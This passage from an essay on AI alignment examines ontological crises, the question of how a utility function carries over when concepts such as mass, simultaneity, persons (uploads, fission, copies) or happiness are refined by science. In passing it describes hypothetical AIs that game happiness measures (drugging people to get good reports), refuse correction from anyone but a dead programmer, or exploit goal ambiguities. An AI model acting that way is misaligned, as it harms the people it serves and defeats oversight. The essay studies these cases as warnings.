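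The physicist David Deutsch, and later Wallace, tried to derive the weights from decision theory. They argue that a rational agent who believes every outcome happens must still bet as if the outcomes followed the Born rule. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds the justification for most of the axioms in Wallace's proof problematic.

The philosopher Huw Price objects in *Decisions, Decisions* (2008) that Everett's ontology gives agents something new to have preferences about. Suppose an agent can choose between ψ and six diamonds for certain. Born weights favour ψ by 7 to 6, but the agent might prefer six diamonds in every branch so that none goes without. This preference would be caution about risk in a single world, but in Everett's world it concerns how to distribute diamonds among branches that all exist.

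In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that a rational believer in Everett's picture knows exactly what will happen, so the Born weights cannot measure her uncertainty. Greaves instead treats them as a "caring measure", meaning how much an agent should care about each branch. Price replies that rationality does not require anyone to care in those proportions.

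A utility function written for one world does not settle this dispute. It still assigns a number to each branch, so the four-part test finds nothing new, but the agent also needs a rule for combining the numbers. How well the goal carries over to quantum theory therefore depends partly on which interpretation the agent adopts. Physics may not be enough to settle that choice, since Arroyo and Arenhart's *Quantum ontology de-naturalized* questions how far anyone can extract an ontology from quantum mechanics.

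### Mass and the present moment

Relativity also splits old concepts. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field discusses "mass" as Newton's followers used the word. They believed that an object's mass is the same for all observers and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In relativity, rest mass satisfies the first belief, while relativistic mass, which increases with speed, satisfies the second. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Field's view, there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and we should say that it "partially refers" to both.

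A one-kilogram block moving at 60 percent of the speed of light has a rest mass of 1 kilogram and a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. This new state maps back to two old states, one for each mass, so the change is a reconceptualization. An agent with the goal of accumulating mass would collect more blocks if "mass" means rest mass, but it could also speed up the blocks it has if "mass" means relativistic mass. Nobody had needed to choose between the two because they differ by less than one part in a trillion at the speed of an airliner. Kuhn goes further than Field in a passage reproduced in *Meaning spaces*, holding that the Newtonian and Einsteinian concepts refer to different things even at low speeds. He may be right about the concepts, but this makes little difference to a goal if both give the same numbers.

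In his blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018), Peter McCluskey deliberately presents a harder case. A programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms builds an AI on the principle that only people who exist now matter morally. He then dies, and the AI accepts corrections from nobody else. Once people have settled distant galaxies, the AI has to decide which of them exist "now", and in relativity the answer depends on how the AI is moving.

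If two copies of the AI differ by 30 kilometres per second in their speed towards a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away (roughly the distance to Andromeda), their "now" in that galaxy differs by about 250 years. The Earth's rotation alone can shift that "now" by almost four years in either direction every day. McCluskey observes that distant people could repeatedly gain and lose their moral importance as the Earth turned. He lists six ways the AI might respond.

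| Rule the AI might adopt | People in that galaxy who matter |
|---|---|
| Use its own motion to define the present | Those already born, by a date that shifts as the AI moves |
| Use one standard frame of reference | Those already born according to that frame |
| Count births from which light could have reached it | Those born more than 2.5 million years ago |
| Count births that its own signals could no longer reach in time | Those born up to 2.5 million years from now |
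| Treat time of birth as irrelevant | Everyone, past or future |
| Ask what the programmer would have chosen without this principle | Depends on the programmer's other aims |

McCluskey thinks that the first rule stays closest to the programmer's criterion and that the others are attempts to serve the aims behind it. He finds all of them somewhat counterintuitive but doesn't claim that any is wrong. Here the rules differ by millions of years under ordinary conditions, so nothing like decoherence makes the choice between them unimportant.

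The diamond goal avoids this problem. On Arbital, Yudkowsky measures how long each atom remains bonded by its Minkowskian interval, which is the time a clock travelling with the atom would show. All observers agree on that figure, even though a diamond on a ship moving at 87 percent of the speed of light yields only half as much utility per Earth year as one left at home. Yudkowsky could write the goal this way because he already knew relativity.

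### Attaching the goal to whatever plays the old role

Yudkowsky defends a general policy for such discoveries in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines that people value warmth in the world, not only the feeling of it. Scientists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people despair and conclude that there was never any heat to value.

In Yudkowsky's view, the conclusion that heat is worthless is a value judgement presented as physics. The scientists discovered only what heat consists of, and the despairing people added the claim that heat is worthless unless it has no parts. He proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y should by default replace X in the utility function, so a warm summer remains better than a cold winter.

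He doesn't claim that logic requires this, since an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be as consistent as one that valued moving particles. He appeals instead to people who are still confused, for whom valuing nothing would be an odd way to resolve the confusion. He also suggests imagining that you had grown up knowing the true physics, without anyone telling you to find it upsetting. What you would have valued then is probably a good translation of what you value now.

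The rescue need not preserve every belief about the old object. If people had believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and decided that they valued the fluid, Arbital suggests they could return to the liking for warmth that came before the theory and attach it to the new physics, rather than look for the most similar thing, such as electricity. McCluskey's last rule does much the same for the programmer, while his first keeps the original wording.

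The policy is less helpful when several things could take over the old role. Yudkowsky himself gives the example of people who valued the "heat" of chili peppers and of fireplaces as one thing. He says they might need a more complicated rescue but gives no procedure for it. Similarly, in physics, rest mass and relativistic mass each play part of the old role of mass. Temperature also has two candidates, atomic motion and heat flow, and an agent that defines temperature's role only by its old formula will choose atomic motion.

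Philosophers of science have met the same problem in defining theoretical terms. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* explains how to define a theory's new terms using terms we already understand. Each new term names, roughly, whatever does what the theory says it does. This works best when only one thing fits. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) concedes that such definitions are imprecise, because nothing decides which of a theory's assumptions belong in them, but he argues that this normally doesn't matter, because what the term refers to is usually settled anyway.

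Hao argues in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that a description can stay exactly true through a change of theory if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. For example, one might describe mass as what a balance compares when objects are at rest on it, which is true in both theories. But the two relativistic masses are equal at rest, so this description does not determine which one an agent should value in a moving block.

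These replies are reassuring about an agent that stays in the conditions its designer knew. But a maximizer has a reason to leave those conditions, because it looks for the outcomes with the highest scores. Two translations of its goal may give the same scores to every block of iron and every diamond anyone has ever seen, yet give very different scores to a block moving at close to the speed of light or a branch that has split a million times.

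## Are uploads and copies new possibilities, or a challenge to the concept of a person?

People's goals may depend on an ontology that differs from that of physics. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world-model contains everyday objects such as coins, and its utility function refers to them. A prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function then receives a list of particles instead of objects, and the robot crashes.

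Wei Dai thinks that people's world-models resemble the robot's. We divide the world into ourselves, other people and dumb matter, and treat all three as basic. In such a model, pain is a tag on a person, and you can be selfish by treating the object tagged "self" differently from the rest. Physics has no such tags, so an AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

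People who learn physics keep functioning because they keep their old model of the world and use physics only for particular predictions, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles make up a person. Wei Dai calls this approach clever but doubts it will work in a future where people have "a zillion copies of themselves" or merge into groups without clear boundaries.

Uploads and copies would make two sorts of goal hard to apply. An agent that tries to maximize the number of flourishing people needs to know what a person is and where one person ends and another begins. An agent that tries to keep a particular person alive, say Dave, also needs to know which later person is Dave. Philosophers have argued about these cases for decades without sorting them by kind of awareness change, so the classifications below are inferences from their views.

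### One upload in place of a body

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes how technicians might one day move a mind to a computer. They freeze a brain, slice it layer by layer and record the neurons and their connections. They then load the record into a program that simulates how the neurons behave. The process destroys the brain and leaves an upload.

Suppose you ring a number and hear a voice. You think it comes from either a recording or a person, and every person you have ever thought of is a living human body. Then it occurs to you that the speaker might be an upload. Your situation has the same structure as Mahtani's case of the singer in the shower:

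| *The Other Tenant* | The voice on the telephone |
|---|---|
| Landlord | Recording |
| Tenant | Person |
| Bob | Living human body |
| Another tenant | Upload |

If the old states are "recording" and "person", the upload splits "person" in two, and the change is a refinement. If they are "recording" and "living human body", the upload is neither, and the change is an expansion. Mahtani expects such cases to be extremely common, because we often know only one way for something to be true before we discover others. She suggests we might call them partial refinements.

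Before anyone thought of uploads, an agent that values persons and an agent that values living human bodies would have had the same utility function. The first agent gives the upload the same utility as any other person, but for the second, the upload's utility is undefined until somebody specifies it.

A third possibility is that the upload belongs with the recordings. Some philosophers hold that consciousness is essentially biological. If they are right, the upload is a machine that talks without experiencing anything, and thinking of it splits the concept "recording" instead of "person". Functionalists disagree, holding that any system with the right causal organization is conscious, whatever its material.

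Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that respond exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. He finds it implausible that consciousness would vanish when a single neuron was replaced. He also finds it implausible that it would fade gradually, because people would then lose whole kinds of experience while insisting that everything seemed normal. He concludes that consciousness most likely stays throughout.

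Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, points out a gap in the argument. He suggests that a computer with unreliable parts that happens to run a mind without errors might produce only 0.85 of a stream of experience. The experience would feel the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a certain pain than when two people do. Consciousness could fade in this way during the replacement without changing how things felt, so there would be no change that anyone failed to notice. Bostrom adds that this undermines only one argument for Chalmers's conclusion, which may still be true.

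Even if the upload is a conscious person, it may not be Dave. Chalmers notes that having the same organization as Dave isn't enough to make it him. If somebody killed Dave, he would be dead even if a molecule-for-molecule twin survived. On psychological theories, Dave survives if his memories and other mental states continue in the right way. On biological theories, he survives only if his brain or his organism does.

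When an agent's goal is to keep Dave alive, the old states are "Dave is alive" and "Dave is dead". Psychological and biological theorists can both treat the upload as a refinement, but they disagree about which state it refines. A psychological theorist considers it a new way of being alive, with a utility of 1, while a biological theorist considers it a new way of being dead, with a utility of 0, even though a computer stores Dave's memories.

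Philosophers are divided on personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 34 percent favoured a psychological theory and 17 percent a biological one. The survey included no question about uploading, but it included one about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In this case, which Derek Parfit had made famous, 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death.

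Chalmers is unsure, but he gives an argument for survival. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with silicon every month for 100 months. It seems wrong to say that he dies in any particular month, so he apparently survives them all. The surgeons could also do the work in hours or seconds, and it is hard to see why doing it all at once should be different. An opponent can reply that Dave survives because of the intermediate stages. Similarly, people often say that a ship remains the same ship when its planks are replaced over the years, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a different ship.

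A whole species can be in Dave's position. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, observes that writers who warn of humanity's extinction rarely specify what "humanity" covers. If we are human organisms, a view called animalism, then we would be extinct in a world where uploads had replaced everybody. On a psychological view, we might still exist. Sauchelli thinks these writers need a conception of "us" wide enough to include some of our descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI systems. Adopting one would mean deciding which old state the new beings belong to.

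### An upload beside a living original

Now suppose the technicians scan Dave's brain without damaging it. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. An agent that counts persons can handle this case easily, because the two have different surroundings and soon have different thoughts. If uploads are persons, the count goes from one to two.

The case is harder for an agent whose goal is that Dave should be alive in ten years. Suppose BioDave dies within a week, while DigiDave runs for decades. If we identify Dave by his body, this state corresponds to "Dave is dead", with a utility of 0, but if we identify him by his memories, it corresponds to "Dave is alive", with a utility of 1.

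Chalmers draws an argument against survival by uploading from this case. BioDave seems entitled to keep Dave's possessions and friends, so it is natural to think that he is Dave and that DigiDave is only a copy. And if DigiDave isn't Dave when the body survives, it is hard to see how destroying the body could make him Dave.

One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely. Dave then survives as BioDave if BioDave exists, and otherwise as DigiDave. Chalmers notes that some will dislike making a person's survival depend on what else exists. The rule also has an ugly consequence if Dave has a week to live. On a simple version of it, he dies with his body if the technicians scan him harmlessly, but lives on as the upload if the scan destroys his body. An agent that followed this rule and wanted him alive in ten years would choose the scan that kills BioDave.

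The rule doesn't settle cases where the claims are equal. Suppose the scan destroys Dave's body and the technicians start two uploads from the same record. Neither upload has a better claim to be Dave. They can't both be Dave, because they would then be the same person as each other, yet one may be happy while the other is in pain. Philosophers usually discuss a medical version of this case, called fission, in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into different bodies and both halves go on working.

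Fission therefore differs from the voice on the telephone, where you can remove the ambiguity by deciding whether the old state was "person" or "living human body". Even if you settle that Dave is his mind and not his body, fission still leaves two candidates for Dave. If one upload stops after a week and the other runs for ten years, that state maps back to both "Dave is dead" and "Dave is alive". The backward map isn't single-valued, so the change is a reconceptualization by the four-part test.

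### Lewis and Parfit on fission

The philosopher David Lewis tried to show that fission doesn't disturb our ordinary concept of a person. In "Survival and Identity", he held that there were two persons all along. He treats a person as made up of stages, or short slices of a life. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, explains that a stage walks, talks and thinks as a person does, but only briefly.

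Two stages are R-related, in Parfit and Lewis's term, if they have enough mental continuity and connectedness. A person is a maximal collection of stages that are all R-related to each other, meaning that no other stage is R-related to all of them. Dave's early stages are R-related to the later stages of both uploads, but the two uploads' later stages are not R-related to each other. This gives two maximal collections, C₁ and C₂, which share their early stages as two roads may share a stretch of tarmac.

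Lewis's view implies that two people sat in Dave's chair before the scan, which sounds odd. *Survival and Identity*, a set of lecture notes on Lewis's paper, explains how he can still count them as one. C₁ and C₂ are "identical at a time" if they have the same stage at that time. Counting by that relation gives one person before the scan and two afterwards.

This solution requires four-dimensionalism, the view that people have parts spread out in time as well as in space. Merricks's *Fission and Personal Identity Over Time* argues that four-dimensionalists can easily defend definite answers about identity after fission, but that philosophers who reject temporal parts have no similar defence. Four-dimensionalists also disagree about what a person is. Ted Sider's *All the World's a Stage* defends the view that each person is a stage, which would make Dave one person before the scan without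 any special way of counting.

In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit argues that Lewis's solution fails because the wrong person survives. Let C₁ be the person whose upload stops after a week. Before the scan, C₁'s stage is R-related to stages ten years later, so he has what Lewis says matters in survival. But those later stages belong to C₂, so if what matters to C₁ is his own survival, he doesn't have it. Parfit also finds it strange to call someone two people only because of what will happen later. He compares it to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations before 1945.

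Lewis replied that C₁ couldn't have wanted only his own survival. Before the scan, a single stage does the thinking for both C₁ and C₂, so it can't want one thing for one of them and something else for the other. They can only share a plural wish. The weak version is that at least one of them survives, and the strong version is that both do. If we write 1 for survival and 0 for death, the value of the weak wish is the higher of the two numbers and the value of the strong wish is the lower. If C₁ dies and C₂ lives, only the weak wish is satisfied.

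He thinks people really have the weak wish, because C₂ clearly gets what matters in survival, and the strong wish is satisfied for neither. He also describes a kind of survival insurance from a novel. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. If that would more or less satisfy your desire to survive, your desire is mainly the weak one.

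On Lewis's view, C₁ and C₂ each lead back to one old person, Dave, so fission refines the list of persons without requiring the agent to give up any part of the old concept. The agent must still choose between the higher number and the lower. Lewis's argument for the higher number may not help it, because the argument depends on C₁ and C₂ sharing a mind. An agent that looks after Dave from outside doesn't share a stage with him, so if it knows which computer will fail, it can want C₁ in particular to survive.

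Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters. On the description he prefers, there are three people, the original and two others. The original is neither of the others, but his relation to each of them is as good as survival. The goal of keeping Dave alive, taken literally, therefore fails whenever he divides, and becoming aware of fission refines the possibility "Dave is dead". But Parfit would say that the goal should refer to the R-relation instead of identity.

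| View | What happens to Dave in fission | Kind of change | Utility if one upload still runs in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | He dies with his body | Refinement of "Dave is dead" | 0 |
| Lewis | He was two persons, and one survives | Refinement of one person into two | 1 by the weak wish, 0 by the strong |
| Parfit | He is neither upload, but has what matters | Reconceptualization | 0 by identity, 1 by the R-relation |

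Parfit replaces identity, which is all or nothing, with the R-relation, which has degrees even in ordinary lives. One of its parts, connectedness, consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. You have more of these links with yourself next year than with yourself at eighty. Parfit thinks it can't be irrational to care less about your distant future for this reason, even if you then act against your long-term self-interest. An agent that gives equal weight to every year of Dave's life would therefore have to reconsider its goal even if nobody ever built an upload.

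Ehring (2021) goes further in *What Matters in Survival*, arguing that no relation to a future person gives you a basic reason to be specially concerned for that person. If this is right, an agent whose goal was to secure whatever matters in survival would face a retraction, since nothing in the new ontology would correspond to that goal.

### A thousand copies of one person

Counting persons was easy while BioDave and DigiDave led different lives. Suppose instead that the scan destroys Dave's body, and a thousand computers then run the same program, each with an identical virtual world. The uploads all have the same thoughts at the same moment, and all are flourishing. If an agent's utility is the number of flourishing persons, Dave contributed 1 to it before the scan.

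Bostrom asks whether there are two streams of experience or only one when two brains are in exactly the same state. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. He leaves open how many persons there are, but the agent can use his answers to count persons if it counts one for each stream.

| What the agent counts | Score for the thousand uploads |
|---|---|
| Living human organisms | 0 |
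| Minds, if a mind is something abstract with many instances | 1 |
| Streams of experience, according to Unification | 1 |
| Streams of experience, according to Duplication, if each unreliable computer produces 0.85 of one | 850 |
| Streams of experience, according to Duplication | 1,000 |

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater gives a reason to take the second row seriously. He argues that uploading a mind is possible only if minds are abstract objects, in which case one person could have many instances, just as *Middlemarch* is one novel with many copies. On this view, anyone who accepts that Dave survived the scan should also accept that the thousand uploads are all one person.

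Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so pain would be no reason against doing it. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, because every possible state of a human brain then almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, nobody could then ever create or prevent an experience, so the counting agent would give every plan the same score and have no reason to do anything.

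He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from evidence. Physicists have measured the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe some observers will misread it as 3.1 kelvin, but we can trust our reading because such mistakes are rare. If identical experiences counted only once, there would be as many mistaken readings as correct ones.

Arnold Zuboff, the only author Bostrom found who rejects Duplication, imagines two identical brains with identical inputs at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap them piece by piece. You never seem to move, yet you end up at the other end of the table, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, one for each brain, whatever we say about which brain has moved. I find Bostrom's case for Duplication persuasive as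 an account of how much experience there is.

In the old ontology no two people ever had exactly the same life, so counting persons and counting different lives always gave the same number. A designer who wanted many different good lives would have written the same utility function as one who wanted many people to enjoy good lives. A thousand uploads with the same life correspond both to "one life" in the old ontology, with utility 1, and to "a thousand persons", with utility 1,000. The uploads therefore don't necessarily have a utility of 1,000 under the designer's goal, and even the goal of counting undergoes a reconceptualization.

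Each rule would make a maximizer behave oddly. An agent that counts only different lives could raise its score from 1 to 1,000 by showing each of 1,000 identical uploads a different number on the wall. Showing 40 numbers to 25 uploads each would give a score of 40. An agent that counts every upload has no reason to vary anything, and would look for the mind that takes the least hardware to keep happy and run as many copies of it as possible.

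Lewis's way of counting has a stranger effect when the agent adds up years of flourishing. Suppose Dave was scanned at 40, all his years were good, and each upload runs for one more good year. By strict identity, there were a thousand persons all along, each with 41 good years, for a total of 41,000. Copying Dave at 40 would then have increased the value of his childhood. If the agent counts by identity at a time, the shared years count only once, and the total is 40 + 1,000 = 1,040. Anyone who adopts Lewis's account of persons should therefore not use strict identity to add up their welfare.

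Political goals raise the same problem. A reader of Wei Dai's post asks what happens to the goal of giving everyone's views equal weight when people can copy themselves. In a town with 900 other voters, the thousand uploads can outvote everyone else if each has a vote. If they have only one vote between them, they must share it even though they may come to disagree.

The uploads may not think of themselves in any of these ways. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, argues that digital minds don't need the narrow idea that a self is a single running instance, but may acquire it because people are shaping AI in their own image. If so, the uploads' answer to how many they are may only reflect an assumption that people built into them.

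### Copies that merge

When copies merge, the number of persons may be unclear even to someone who accepts Duplication. Bostrom describes how one computer could gradually become two if every wire and component were sliced lengthwise and a sheet of insulation were slipped between the halves. Before the insulation goes in, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would flow through the lower half, so the halves act as one system. Afterwards each half can compute independently, and Bostrom concludes that there are two minds.

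If the process runs backwards, two minds become one. If the insulation is imperfect and lets signals through at random, there is no sharp point at which the second mind disappears. Bostrom considers two ways to describe a stage in between. We could say that there are, for example, 1.78 streams of experience, or that it is indeterminate whether there are one or two. He prefers fractions, partly because they let us state facts that our old concept of a mind was too coarse to express. The old ontology had states for one person and for two, but none for 1.78. An agent that counts persons can accept the fraction or round it, and its old utility function doesn't determine which.

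In this example the merging minds are identical, so the remaining stream contains everything that was in both. An agent that counts every stream would still try to prevent the merger, because its score would fall from 2 to 1, while an agent that counts distinct lives would be indifferent.

Suppose that Dave divides every morning, his two uploads spend the day apart, and they merge every evening into one person who remembers both uploads' days. Lewis's account treats merging as it treats fission, so two persons who were separate come to share their later stages. But a maximal collection of stages can follow either upload on each day, because the evening merger connects each of Monday's uploads with both of Tuesday's. After ten days there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such collections, and therefore that many persons, though no more than two uploads ever ran at once. Counting by identity at a time again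 avoids this absurdity, since it gives two persons each day and one each night.

The problem is harder if Dave merges with somebody else. Suppose he and Eve become one mind with both sets of memories. Before the merger, Dave wanted to live by the sea and Eve in the mountains. An agent that had to satisfy both of them would trace the merged mind back to both, and a house by the sea is worth 1 to Dave and 0 to Eve. The merged mind may also have wishes that neither of them had. If many people merge, some only partly, the agent may be unable to tell where one person stops and the next begins. Lewis and Parfit disagreed about which later person was Dave, but both could assume that the later people were easy to tell apart.

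### Whether any translation is good enough

Wei Dai raises the possibility that no translation of our goals exists. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept a new version of their goals only if it rested on some principle. But evolution assembled our models of the world piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate them into the terms of physics. In that case, he suggests, some feelings of nihilism would be legitimate.

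He doesn't think people have already come through a comparable crisis. LessWrong's wiki offers the loss of faith in God as an example, but he regards a world without gods as the special case in which the number of gods is zero. If a believer already had a state for "no gods", losing faith is only ordinary learning. One reader objects that the effect on a goal can still be drastic. Someone who cared about God's displeasure above everything else may have ignored all other considerations, which are suddenly the only ones left. Both points are fair, because a small change in an ontology can remove most of what a goal was about. With copies, by contrast, every person the old goal was about is still there, and the trouble is how to count them.

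Another reader thinks that Wei Dai's problem has too many solutions. If a translation only has to make the robot collect change as it did in its owner's house, a great many translations will work. The same is true of the thousand uploads, where rules that agree about every person who has lived so far give scores of 0, 1, 850 and 1,000.

Having many solutions doesn't remove Wei Dai's worry, because the rules' agreement about the past also makes the choice between them look arbitrary. An agent could ask its designer which rule to use, but the designer formed the concept of a person in a world without copies and would have to make a new decision.

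## Is happiness refined, reduced or replaced by neuroscience?

A designer who has decided how to count persons may also care about how they feel. Suppose the old ontology gives each person a single level of happiness at each moment, from 0 to 10, and the utility of a future is the total of these levels. People estimate the level by whether a person enjoys what she is doing, wants to continue, and later remembers it fondly. As long as these signs agree, nobody has to say which of them is happiness. The agent then learns neuroscience and starts to describe people by their brain activity, and each sign may depend on a different brain system.

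Writers on AI alignment often mention happiness, but mostly to warn against it as a goal. For example, an AI that measured happiness by asking people could give everybody MDMA and collect excellent reports. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, a LessWrong essay, asks whether anything that makes us happy is also worth caring about for its own sake. It treats whether all happiness fits on one scale as a separate question, and allows that some kinds may not be convertible into others. Neuroscience makes the second question pressing. Nobody in this literature seems to have worked through happiness as an ontological crisis, so the classifications here are inferences from psychology and the philosophy of mind.

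### Liking without wanting

Dopamine is a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The leading theory in the 1980s was that it produced pleasure, and that animals deprived of it stopped eating because they no longer enjoyed food. The psychologist Kent Berridge tested this with facial expressions. Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter, and rats do much the same. So an experimenter can drip sugar water into a rat's mouth through a tube and count the tongue movements, even if the rat never chooses to eat.

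*Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) reported that rats stopped eating and drinking after a toxin destroyed their dopamine cells, but reacted to tastes much as before. On average they had kept about 15 percent of their dopamine, which might have been enough for pleasure, so Berridge and Terry Robinson later ran a stricter version. They injected the toxin into 28 rats and analysed the 12 that refused all food throughout the tests. They kept these rats alive by feeding them a liquid diet through a stomach tube. Eight of the 12 had lost more than 98 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region deep in the brain. Three of these had lost more than 99 percent both there and in the nucleus accumbens, a neighbouring region involved in reward. But when given sugar water, the rats licked their lips about as often as healthy rats did, and more often for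 a stronger solution.

The tongue movements might have been only a brainstem reflex, with no pleasure behind them. To check, the two researchers gave the rats a new sweet taste followed by a drug that causes nausea, and repeated this pairing until they had done it three times. A brainstem cut off from the rest of the brain cannot learn from this, but the dopamine-depleted rats learned to gape at the taste, as healthy rats did. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food taste better to normal rats, also worked on them. In the three rats with the least dopamine, it raised pleased reactions to sugar water from an average of about 5 to about 14, although three rats are too few for a reliable result.

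Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, use "liking" for the reaction that survived and "wanting" for the motivation that disappeared. They report the same separation in people. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want a reward but not of how much they like it. Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, give milkshakes normal liking ratings even when they are apathetic towards them. Addiction can produce the opposite pattern, because repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to reminders of the drug for months or years. They then want the drug more without enjoying it more.

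"Wanting" is in quotation marks because people can have it without knowing. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for a very low dose of cocaine and one for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were trying them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2008) similarly distinguishes core "liking" reactions, which need not be conscious, from the conscious experience of pleasure. A rat's tongue movements are direct evidence only of "liking". So a designer who wants people to be happy already has four quantities to choose from: "liking", felt pleasure, "wanting" and felt desire.

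### Whether the division still stands

Robinson and Berridge were reviewing their own theory, so findings from other researchers matter, and some recent ones support it. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, people with major depression wanted food less than other people did when they first saw pictures of it, but did not expect to like it any less. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, considers the rival theory that dopamine only signals errors in predicting rewards. After learning that a cue predicts food, some rats approach the cue, while others go straight to where the food will arrive. Blocking dopamine disrupts the first behavior but not the second, which suggests that dopamine makes the cue itself attractive.

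Brain imaging supports the division between wanting and liking less decisively. In *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, the nucleus accumbens responded most clearly while people anticipated food, and a region at the front of the brain responded most when juice arrived. The researchers say they inferred the link to wanting and liking, because they did not ask people how much they enjoyed the juice.

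Other findings count against a clean split. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that rats given dopamine-blocking drugs lick sugar water in shorter bursts, as they do when it is diluted, which suggests that they enjoy it less. In *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus*, rats released less dopamine in response to a sugar solution after they had come to associate it with nausea. Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that the theory can, but acknowledge that some researchers think opioid use does not need the dopamine system at all.

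The nausea result is compatible with the division, since a rat that stops liking a taste also stops wanting it, and the earlier rats learned the same aversion with almost no dopamine. The licking result is harder to reconcile with it. But these disputes are mostly about which chemical does what. The goal of happiness depends on whether liking and wanting can occur separately, and there is good evidence that they can.

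*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, accepts that wanting can separate from reward but treats this as an exception. On this view, wanting normally works through how rewarding something is, and the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. If that is right, a single scale of happiness worked for almost everyone who used it. It would not work for an agent whose goal was to raise happiness, because such an agent would have a reason to interfere with dopamine.

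### Felt pain and remembered pain

Liking and wanting can differ at a single moment. How people feel during an experience can also differ from how they remember it later.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials, and the students adjusted a dial during both to show their discomfort from 0 to 14. Given the choice, 22 students chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people made the same choice.

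Discomfort was about 8.4 after a minute in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 during the longer trial's extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no improvement, only five chose it.

The researchers explain this with a peak-and-end rule. People judge a past episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its last, and give little weight to its length. Suppose, for simplicity, that discomfort stood at 8.4 for the whole first minute and then fell steadily to 5.7:

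| Measure of discomfort | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total felt (points × seconds) | 504 | 715.5 |
| Average of the worst and last moments | 8.4 | 7.05 |

An agent that minimizes felt discomfort would choose the short trial, and one that minimizes remembered discomfort would choose the long one. Kahneman and colleagues regard the students' choice as a mistake. They doubt that anyone who chose the long trial would turn down a dry towel after the first 60 seconds. The argument is persuasive, but it relies on how people feel at the time, and the old scale of happiness never gave that priority over how they remember feeling.

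Redelmeier and Kahneman found similar results among hospital patients, who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The examinations lasted 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how patients judged them afterwards. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman then tested whether a milder ending would improve the memory. For a random half of 682 patients, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients rated the pain of the last few minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others, and the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9.

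The difference in overall ratings is small, and the trial does not fit the peak-and-end rule neatly. Average pain correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.56) than the worst moment (0.44) or the last three minutes (0.33) did. The length of the procedure correlated only weakly with them (0.10), so duration neglect looks better established than the rule that explains it. The milder ending may also have had a medical benefit. Later, 53 percent of the patients who received it returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the others, but the difference was statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history and findings.

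### Pain that does not bother the patient

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition that can follow damage to the insula, part of the brain's cortex. People who have it say they feel pain when a doctor pricks them, and they can often tell where it is and how strong it is. But they do not pull away, and some smile.

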